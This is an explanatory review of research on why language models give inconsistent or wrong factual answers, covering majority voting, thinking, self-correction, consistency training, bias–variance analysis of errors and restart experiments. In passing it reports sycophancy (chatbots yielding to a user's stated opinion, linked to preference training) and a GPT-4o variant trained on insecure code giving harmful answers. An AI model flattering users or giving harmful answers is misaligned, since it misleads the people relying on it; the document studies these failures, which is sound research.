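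Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions, with 64 samples per question. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5 7B and on 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, so the losses must have been smaller on average than the gains. If a model answers a question correctly in 5% of samples, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by only five points. If it answers correctly in 40% of samples and its wrong answers are scattered, voting can raise its accuracy by 60 points. Agreement was a poor guide to whether the most common answer was correct. Among the questions with the most agreement, that answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and only 28.6% for Llama.

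Voting helps stronger models less. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, had a second model pick the most consistent of several answers. With 15 answers per problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 98% to 99.6%, using about 15 times as many tokens. Loo considers this wasteful, although it removed four fifths of the remaining errors. For the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 20 answers raised accuracy by 0.4 points, or one question in 250, on questions that combine several facts. Much of this extra sampling can be avoided by stopping once the answers converge. A method Loo cites that does this used up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy.

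### How thinking helps a model recall a fact

Voting can only choose among answers a model already gives, but thinking can make the right answer more likely. Thinking recovered many of the stored facts that Calderon and colleagues found models couldn't recall directly. This is puzzling, because there is nothing to work out when someone asks for a year or a name.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how thinking affects answers to factual questions in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with thinking on or off. It used 2,000 questions and up to 100 samples per question. Thinking raised accuracy on a single try and often helped even more with many tries. With enough tries, Qwen3-32B got nearly twice as many SimpleQA questions right at least once with thinking on as with it off. Thinking did not clearly help more on questions that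 needed several steps than on simple ones, although the set contained few multi-step questions.

The extra tokens may help by giving the model more computation before it answers, regardless of their content. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original's length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a second set of questions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the benefit didn't come just from switching to thinking mode. On SimpleQA, more filler lowered accuracy beyond about 2,000 tokens.

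Ordinary thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9% on the same two sets. On a single try, meaningless filler produced at least three quarters of the gain that ordinary thinking did. The gap between them widened when the model had many tries, which suggests that the content of the thinking matters most for facts that are hard for the model to recall.

Gekhman and colleagues call their second explanation factual priming, meaning that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. They extracted the facts from the model's thinking, removed any that gave the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking off. The facts helped more than filler of similar length. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, the model named the wrong man. It correctly named Birendra when given the facts about the other kings from its earlier thinking, but named the seventh king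 when given filler.

The test may overstate the effect of priming. The researchers removed a statement only if it explicitly linked the answer to the question, so the answer could still appear elsewhere in the list. A list of nine kings also rules out nine wrong answers.

### When the thinking contains false statements

A model that recalls related facts while reasoning can also invent false ones. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in the reasoning. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of answers were right when all the checked facts were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On their other question set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

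Hard questions probably cause both kinds of error, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs with a false statement still did worse, but by much less. The size of this effect is uncertain because some of the rates come from as few as ten runs, and noise in those rates would by itself flatten the researchers' fitted line. The comparison also does not prove that the false statement caused the wrong answer, because a model that starts by confusing two people may get both the details and the answer wrong.

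Choosing only runs whose stated facts were all true raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the other set. These gains are modest for a method that has to check every fact against the web.

### More thinking, more answers

Even Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model in the *Nature* study by Kalai and colleagues, answered more than a quarter of the SimpleQA questions wrongly. Longer thinking doesn't reliably reduce such errors. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied how long 14 reasoning models thought about factual questions. For most models, accuracy did not improve consistently, although turning thinking on at all could still help. With longer thinking, the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by more than 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b,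 a smaller open model from OpenAI.

Most of this change came from the models answering more or fewer questions. At the higher setting, 95% of gpt-oss-20b's new errors on SimpleQA were on questions that it had previously declined to answer. Grok 3 mini made fewer errors, but in 93% of the cases where longer thinking prevented an error, it declined to answer instead of answering correctly.

In one example, gpt-oss-20b started with "maybe in 2005", made up supporting details, and ended fairly sure of the wrong year. This looks much like hallucination snowballing, except that the model commits to the error during its thinking rather than in its opening word. Zhao and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that the gains are limited because more computation can't add information about an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, that the model never stored.

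Thinking also makes the remaining errors more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, using eight answers per question on five tests. With thinking on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the 32B model, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49% on competition mathematics and from 61% to 74% on graduate-level science.

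A thinking model gets fewer questions wrong, and those may be the ones with an especially tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only the questions on which both modes made at least two errors. Nine comparisons still had enough questions, and the chance of a match rose in all of them.

With thinking, these models got fewer than half of their answers right on 14% of questions on average, down from 37% without it. Thinking made them more accurate, but when they did give a wrong answer, they were more likely to repeat it if asked again.

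### Why checking can be easier than answering

Checking an answer can be easier than producing one. A single multiplication shows that 13 × 745 isn't 9677, while proving that 9677 is prime takes many divisions. Similarly, a model may recognise a name that it failed to produce. But checking loses this advantage when it requires the same fact as answering. If a model has stored the wrong birthday, it will probably approve that birthday too. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own, which biases their reviews of their own answers.

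Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, measured how often a model's judgement agrees with its answer. In their example, ChatGPT answered that 7 + 8 is 15, then called "7+8=15" false. A model that approved everything would seem perfectly consistent, so for some tasks they asked for a deliberately wrong answer half the time, and for others they shuffled the options. GPT-4 was consistent in 76% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. It was consistent in 95% of cases on trivia and 62% on arithmetic puzzles that required planning.

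Disagreement shows that at least one of the two responses is wrong, or that the model failed to write the wrong answer it was meant to. Agreement shows much less, because both responses can rest on the same misconception.

### Asking a model to correct itself

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and answer again. The models received no outside information about whether they were right.

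| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Earlier studies had reported large improvements, but they used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising. On a multiple-choice test, even random new guesses would raise the score under that rule.

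A review has to be very selective to help an accurate model. If a is the accuracy of the first answers, b the share of right answers that the review spoils and c the share of wrong answers that it repairs, then

new accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

If a review makes 5% of correct answers wrong and corrects 30% of wrong answers, it raises accuracy from 50% to 62.5% but lowers it from 90% to 88.5%. At GPT-4's accuracy of 95.5%, the review would raise accuracy only if the percentage of wrong answers it corrected were more than 21 times the percentage of correct answers it made wrong.

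The wording of the request also affects accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on common sense questions fell from 84% to 81.5% when the prompt said the answer could be correct or incorrect, and to 74.5% when the prompt asked the model to find the problems if the answer was wrong. Some of the loss in accuracy may therefore come from the same tendency that makes chatbots give in when a user objects.

These are old models, and developers have since made correction part of training, as in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) describes earlier research in which rewarding correct final answers was enough to make models backtrack and question themselves. Reasoning models can therefore correct themselves before they answer. When Ku turned thinking off in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, their accuracy on the US law school admission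 test fell by up to eight percentage points. Voting made no meaningful difference on this test, but the leading models already scored 97–99% on the larger set of questions, so voting could have added at most three percentage points.

Separate rounds of review compare poorly with sampling more answers. Huang and colleagues found that several copies of GPT-3.5 debating a problem reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports that the self-revision methods Self-Refine and Reflexion also did worse than repeated sampling using the same number of tokens, in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

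A check can correct some wrong majority answers and spoil some right ones, and accuracy alone can hide this. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) therefore counts the two separately. When three open reasoning models checked answers by running programs, similar gains in accuracy came with different numbers of spoiled answers.

### Training for consistency

*Position* (2026) argues that developers should train models directly for consistency, which often requires no outside source of correct answers. Li and colleagues had already tried this. They collected a model's answers and its judgements of them, kept only the pairs in which the two agreed, trained the model on those, and repeated the process. The consistency of Alpaca-30B, an early open model, rose from 60% to 93%. The quality of its answers improved by about 15% and the accuracy of its judgements by about 6%, without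 any labelled answers.

Keeping only the answers a model judges to be right can raise accuracy by filtering out errors. Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time and judges its answers correctly 70% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Out of every 100 answers, it approves 42 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 78% of the approved answers are right. But if it approves wrong answers as often as right ones, 60% of the approved answers are right, the same as before, and training on them only makes the model more consistent.

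Rewarding agreement across paraphrases can also improve accuracy. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) took a model that answers from retrieved documents and rewarded it for giving similar answers to different wordings of a question. Accuracy on trivia questions rose even when agreement was the only reward. The paper's explanation is that an invented answer seldom recurs across different wordings and documents. This is plausible for open questions but much less so for yes-or-no questions.

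*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a medical-image model that learned to answer "Yes" to every yes-or-no question when trained only for consistency. Its answers were almost perfectly consistent, but its accuracy fell to chance. To prevent this, the researchers added a second training goal, matching the correct answers. Yu and colleagues also require correctness in one of their measures, which counts a question as right only if the model answers every accepted paraphrase of it correctly.

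## Which experiments can tell the causes apart?

On a test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, a model that always answers "Yes" and a model that answers at random are both right half the time. Repeating the test distinguishes them, because the first model gets the same questions wrong in every run, while the second gets different questions wrong each time.

### A consistent part and a varying part

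Statisticians call the consistent part of an error bias and the varying part variance:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The error is the average squared distance from a perfect score of 1. Bias is the distance between the model's average score and 1, and variance measures how far single answers scatter around that average. If a model answers a two-option question correctly with probability p, its average score is p, and the formula becomes

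1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) defines error-incoherence as variance divided by error, each summed over all questions. It is zero for the model that always answers "Yes" and only 50% for the random model, because the random model's average score of 0.5 falls short of 1, and that consistent shortfall also counts as error.

Error-incoherence is therefore a stricter measure of inconsistency than the everyday sense of the word. In 2025, about 30% of ChatGPT's errors on the 719 marketing and management hypotheses were on hypotheses that it sometimes got right. But its error-incoherence was at most about 16%, because roughly half of the error on those hypotheses counts as bias.

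### Longer reasoning and more varied errors

Hägele and colleagues measured error-incoherence in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about how a model would react to things like being disconnected. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For the science and knowledge questions, they drew three samples with each of ten sets of worked examples, so the variance includes the effect of context as well as random sampling.

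Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Those questions were harder, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning than the median for that question were clearly more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

Larger reasoning budgets had the opposite effect, raising accuracy and slightly lowering error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The two results are compatible because only the budget result comes from an intervention. The researchers set the budget, whereas a model may reason for longer in a particular run because that run is already going badly.

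As the Qwen3 models got larger, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed flat or rose on the hardest ones, although the rise was noisy. Averaging several answers had a much clearer effect. In a test that used 320 o4-mini answers to each GPQA question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If error-incoherence starts at 50%, averaging 32 answers cuts it to 3%, but slightly more than half of the original error remains.

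### Why the varying share can rise as a model improves

If a model answers a two-option question correctly with probability p, its error-incoherence is the variance p(1 − p) divided by the error 1 − p, which equals p. A model that improves from p = 0.1 to p = 0.4 on a hard question makes a third fewer errors, but its error-incoherence quadruples.

Improvement can also lower error-incoherence when it is measured over several questions. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 10% of the time, which gives an error-incoherence of 25%. If accuracy on the first question rises to 95%, error-incoherence falls to 14%, because most of the remaining error comes from the question the model nearly always gets wrong. Rising accuracy alone could therefore produce the pattern Hägele and colleagues found, in which error-incoherence falls on easy questions and rises on hard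 ones.

The identity holds exactly for each software test in SWE-bench, because a repair either passes or fails. It holds only roughly for the study's main multiple-choice figures, where the error measure is different and models can give a probability for each option. With more than two options, error-incoherence also depends on how the wrong answers are spread. If a model is right 40% of the time, its error-incoherence is 40% when all its errors are the same wrong answer and 60% when they are split equally among three wrong answers.

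If long and short runs are equally accurate, higher error-incoherence in the long runs suggests that their wrong answers are more spread out. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation unrelated to the models, which is that a long argument can plausibly justify more of the options than a short one.

### Consistent errors have more than one cause

A model that has learned that Sydney is Australia's capital will give the same wrong answer every time, so consistent errors can come from learning something false as well as from misalignment, meaning the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. Hägele and colleagues write that failures dominated by bias will look like misalignment. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects on LessWrong that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias from a tendency to behave in a certain way.

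A fault caused by training can also appear as variance. The version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. If every question had the same 20% chance of getting a harmful answer, error-incoherence would be 80%, even though the training caused all the harmful answers.

RobertM also argues that the results on model size are mixed and that the word "incoherence" suggests something broader to readers. One author conceded the point about the word and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein, another author, apologised for the accompanying blog post and revised it, but defended the paper's finding that larger models are not reliably less incoherent.

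### Seven tests

To find out why a model answered a question wrongly, researchers have to change one thing at a time and see whether the answer changes. For each cause, the table shows the results to expect if that cause alone produced the wrong answer.

| Test | Missing fact | Unlucky draw | Early error | Preference training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use greedy decoding and fix the rounding | One answer, usually wrong | Right every time | Wrong every time if the wrong opening is more probable | The answer raters prefer, every time |
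| Draw many samples | Scattered wrong answers | Right answer most common | Final answer depends on the opening | Preferred answer most common |
| Restart just before and just after the first error | Mostly wrong from both points | Mostly right from before the error | Right far more often from before than from after | Mostly wrong from both points |
| Check a supporting claim in a fresh session | Unreliable verdict | Claim rejected | Claim rejected | Claim rejected |
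| Remove the user's opinion | No change | No change | No change | Right more often |
| Compare checkpoints before and after preference training | Wrong at both | Varied answers at both | Errors defended at both | Opinion matters more after training |
| Supply the missing fact | Right | Right slightly more often | Right if the fact comes before the error | May still agree with the user |

A stored fact that is hard to recall produces much the same results as a missing one, except that the right answer appears in some samples. No single test separates all four causes. For instance, checking a claim in a fresh session only helps identify missing facts.

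An experimenter who supplies only one of several missing facts might also wrongly conclude that missing facts were not the problem. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) gave models the correct answers to some intermediate steps of questions that depend on several linked facts. Giving one answer made confident errors more pronounced, while giving three, which left little to fill in, removed the effect.

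### Restarting an answer

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) takes an answer produced by greedy decoding, samples new endings from every token in it, and records the final answers. *Forking Fast* (2026), which looks for ways to do this with less computation, finds that the mix of final answers stays stable over long stretches and then changes suddenly, sometimes after a single token. Such a token can decide the answer even when it is not a false statement.

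Researchers can check any restart experiment by restarting a random selection of answers with unchanged settings, for example at token 200. Accuracy should stay the same on average, because a model's overall accuracy is its accuracy from each beginning onwards, averaged over all the beginnings it might write.

In *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), accuracy dropped sharply when a small Llama model restarted its answers at the 25th or 200th token. The paper concludes that such models become locked into a line of reasoning. But lock-in would preserve right answers as well as wrong ones, so it can't explain a drop in average accuracy. The drop seems more likely to come from a difference in settings between the original and restarted answers.

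The check doesn't apply to answers chosen because they were wrong, because those tend to improve on any restart. To separate this tendency from a real effect of the early error, researchers need to compare these answers with right answers cut at the same points. *FoE* (2026) restarted correct solutions and found that the first solution a reasoning model reached went wrong afterwards in under 1% of cases. Later correct solutions in the same reasoning went wrong more often.

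*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) used 131 mathematics questions that each of its five models had answered both rightly and wrongly, which rules out a complete lack of ability as the cause of the wrong answers. For each model and question, it cut one wrong answer at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and sampled 32 continuations from each point. The continuations' accuracy has to approach zero by the end of a wrong answer, so the useful information is how early it falls.

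*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) restarts each wrong answer from just before its first error, allows 32 tries from there, and counts a question as solved if any try gives a right answer. It compares this with 32 fresh attempts per question. The comparison is unequal because a question with ten wrong answers gets 320 tries. If each try had a 1% chance of success, the extra tries would raise the chance of solving the question from 28% to 96%, even if the correct beginnings didn't help.

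Researchers also have to find the first error, and models are poor at this. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) chose restart points by measuring how often agents succeeded from each step. Restarting there raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the step GPT-6 Astra identified as the error lowered it to 0.37. An older judge, o3, placed the error in failed runs at step 44 on average, while the measured restart points averaged step 7.

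Restarting only at paragraph breaks takes less compute. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) found that paragraph breaks made up only 2–3% of the positions in four models' wrong answers but 18–35% of the positions where the next token was most uncertain. Most of these uncertain positions were still elsewhere, and the final answer doesn't necessarily depend on a token just because the model was uncertain about it.

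A related experiment replaces a model's earlier steps with correct ones. In *ASCENT* (2026), a benchmark of clinical cases, o3-mini scored 0.82 out of 1 on the third diagnostic step when it received the correct earlier diagnosis, and 0.03 when it received its own. It made a wrong diagnosis at some step in 275 cases and recovered in none of them. But the gap between the two scores was already 0.52 at step 1, so accumulated errors may not explain all of it.

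### An invented question, worked through

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether Lagos is the capital of Nigeria and adds, "I think it is." The government moved from Lagos to Abuja in 1991, so many older texts name Lagos as the capital. Apart from that date, all the numbers in this example are invented.

The chatbot starts with "No" 60% of the time and "Yes" 40% of the time. After "No", it always explains correctly that the capital is Abuja. After "Yes", it corrects itself 10% of the time and otherwise defends its answer, for example by claiming that the National Assembly meets in Lagos. Its chance of a correct answer is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. In this run, the chatbot draws "Yes" and defends it.

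| Test | Invented result |
| --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding with fixed rounding | Right every time |
| 100 samples | 64 right, 36 wrong, all 36 starting with "Yes" |
| Restart before the first word | 64% right |
| Restart after "Yes" | 10% right |
| Ask in a fresh session where the National Assembly meets | "Abuja" 98% of the time |
| Remove "I think it is" | 82% right |
| Use the checkpoint from before preference training | 64% right with the opinion, 73% without it |
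| State in the question that the government moved to Abuja | 97% right |

The error depended on a random draw, as the greedy result suggests, but sampling could cause this much error only because "Yes" had a probability of 40%. The restarts show how much that word matters, since accuracy was 54 points lower when restarting after "Yes" than before it. The fresh session shows that the chatbot can recall a fact that contradicts its own explanation.

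The user's opinion lowers accuracy by 18 points in the finished chatbot and by 9 points in the earlier checkpoint, so preference training accounts for half of the drop in the chatbot. Comparing the checkpoints only on the user's original message, which includes the opinion, would miss this, because both get it right 64% of the time. Preference training raised accuracy on the neutral question from 73% to 82%, but the stronger effect of the opinion cancelled that gain.

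The 36 errors can't be divided into separate shares for each cause, because each error needed an uncertain opening, an unlucky draw and an explanation that supported the wrong answer. Greedy decoding would prevent all 36, and so would making the chatbot always correct itself after "Yes". Removing the opinion would prevent 18, and supplying the fact would prevent 33. These figures add up to 123 because several of these changes can prevent the same error. The order of the tests also matters, because removing the opinion first leaves only 18 errors for greedy decoding to prevent.

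### Faults that look like inconsistency

Mistakes in grading can make a consistent model look inconsistent. Suppose a model answers a question correctly all ten times it is asked, but the grader misjudges 5% of answers at random. The chance that all ten are marked right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of such questions would appear to have mixed results. A grader that always rejects a particular spelling, as with "Pasek and Paul" in Mehta's test of agents, can instead make a right answer look like a consistent error.

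Wrong or outdated reference answers also make a correct model look consistently wrong. If 2% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 98% and all of its measured error is bias. Hägele and colleagues assume that no reference answers are wrong. This assumption matters more as models improve, because wrong reference answers then account for a larger share of the measured error.

An ambiguous question can get different answers even when the model is reliable on the facts. A model asked when England last won a major football trophy may answer 1966 in one run, interpreting the question as being about the men's team, and 2025 in another, interpreting it to include the women's team. Specifying the team would show whether the answers differed only because of the ambiguity or because the model is unreliable on the facts.

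Grading answers only as right or wrong hides some changes. Faghih and colleagues found that paraphrasing a mathematics problem could change a model's answer without changing its grade, since the model can replace one wrong number with another. Variation caused by a hidden change in the prompt can also look random. Some systems insert the current date into a model's instructions, and *Dating the Model* (2026) identifies this date as a source of variation that earlier research had overlooked.

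With several runs of each wording, researchers can split the variance into three parts:

total variance = between questions + between wordings + between runs

Suppose a question has two wordings, and a model answers one correctly 90% of the time and the other 10%. The variance between wordings is 0.16 and the variance between runs is 0.09. If the model answered each wording correctly half the time, the variances would be 0 and 0.25. Average accuracy is 50% in both cases, and with one run per wording the results would look alike.

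*Brittlebench* (2026) uses a simpler two-part split, so it treats its figure for wording as an upper limit that may include variation between runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging over questions, wordings and runs does not remove the effects of the chosen model, temperature and scoring method. Even 30 runs can miss a right answer that a model gives only rarely.

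### Several tests on the same questions

No published study appears to have run all seven tests on the same questions. Two studies from 2026 each combine some of them.

In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) asked three models 200 questions from SimpleQA at temperature zero. They selected 111 answers in which a model stated a wrong fact and then built on it. In one version they replaced the wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue, and in another they used a different wrong fact. They also asked each question again without the earlier answer.

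With the right fact in place, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. The different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much. The models answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly when asked each one again on its own. Sadi and colleagues conclude that what a model has already written affects its later claims, but that these first errors came from missing knowledge rather than suppressed knowledge.

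Part of the fall was probably inevitable, because the researchers had chosen original answers that contained claims built on an error. Almost any new continuation would tend to contain fewer such claims. Rewording the original wrong fact without changing its meaning would have shown how much of the fall this explained. Asking the whole question again is also a harder test than the one Zhang and colleagues used for snowballing. They asked models only to judge a supporting claim, and a model that can't name the right answer may still recognise that its explanation is false.

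Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, varied the wording, the instructions and the decoding settings. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on short factual questions, with up to 30 paraphrases and five decoding settings for each. Of the questions that the models first got wrong, 62% came out right in at least one variation and 36% never did, without the model ever expressing doubt. (Kim and colleagues call these persistent errors confabulations, although other researchers use that word for answers that vary arbitrarily.)

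When one of the instructions allowed the models to say "I don't know", the 36% fell to 4%, and the share of questions on which a model was never right but expressed doubt at least once rose from 2% to 32%. Many of the persistent errors were therefore guesses the models could have avoided by abstaining.

The 62% is weaker evidence that the models had the facts. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases didn't give the answers away, but the models answered a typical question in this group correctly on only 13–17% of its paraphrases. A model choosing at random among six or seven plausible names would do about as well. Methods that supply outside information corrected only about 20% of the persistent errors, a smaller share than of the other errors. If those facts were missing, either the methods often failed to supply them or the models didn't use them.

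Neither study varied the user's opinion or compared checkpoints, so neither provides evidence about preference training. Sadi and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment on questions that each model answers correctly when asked alone. This would cover most of the table if half of those questions also included a user's opinion and the experiment used a model whose earlier checkpoints are public.
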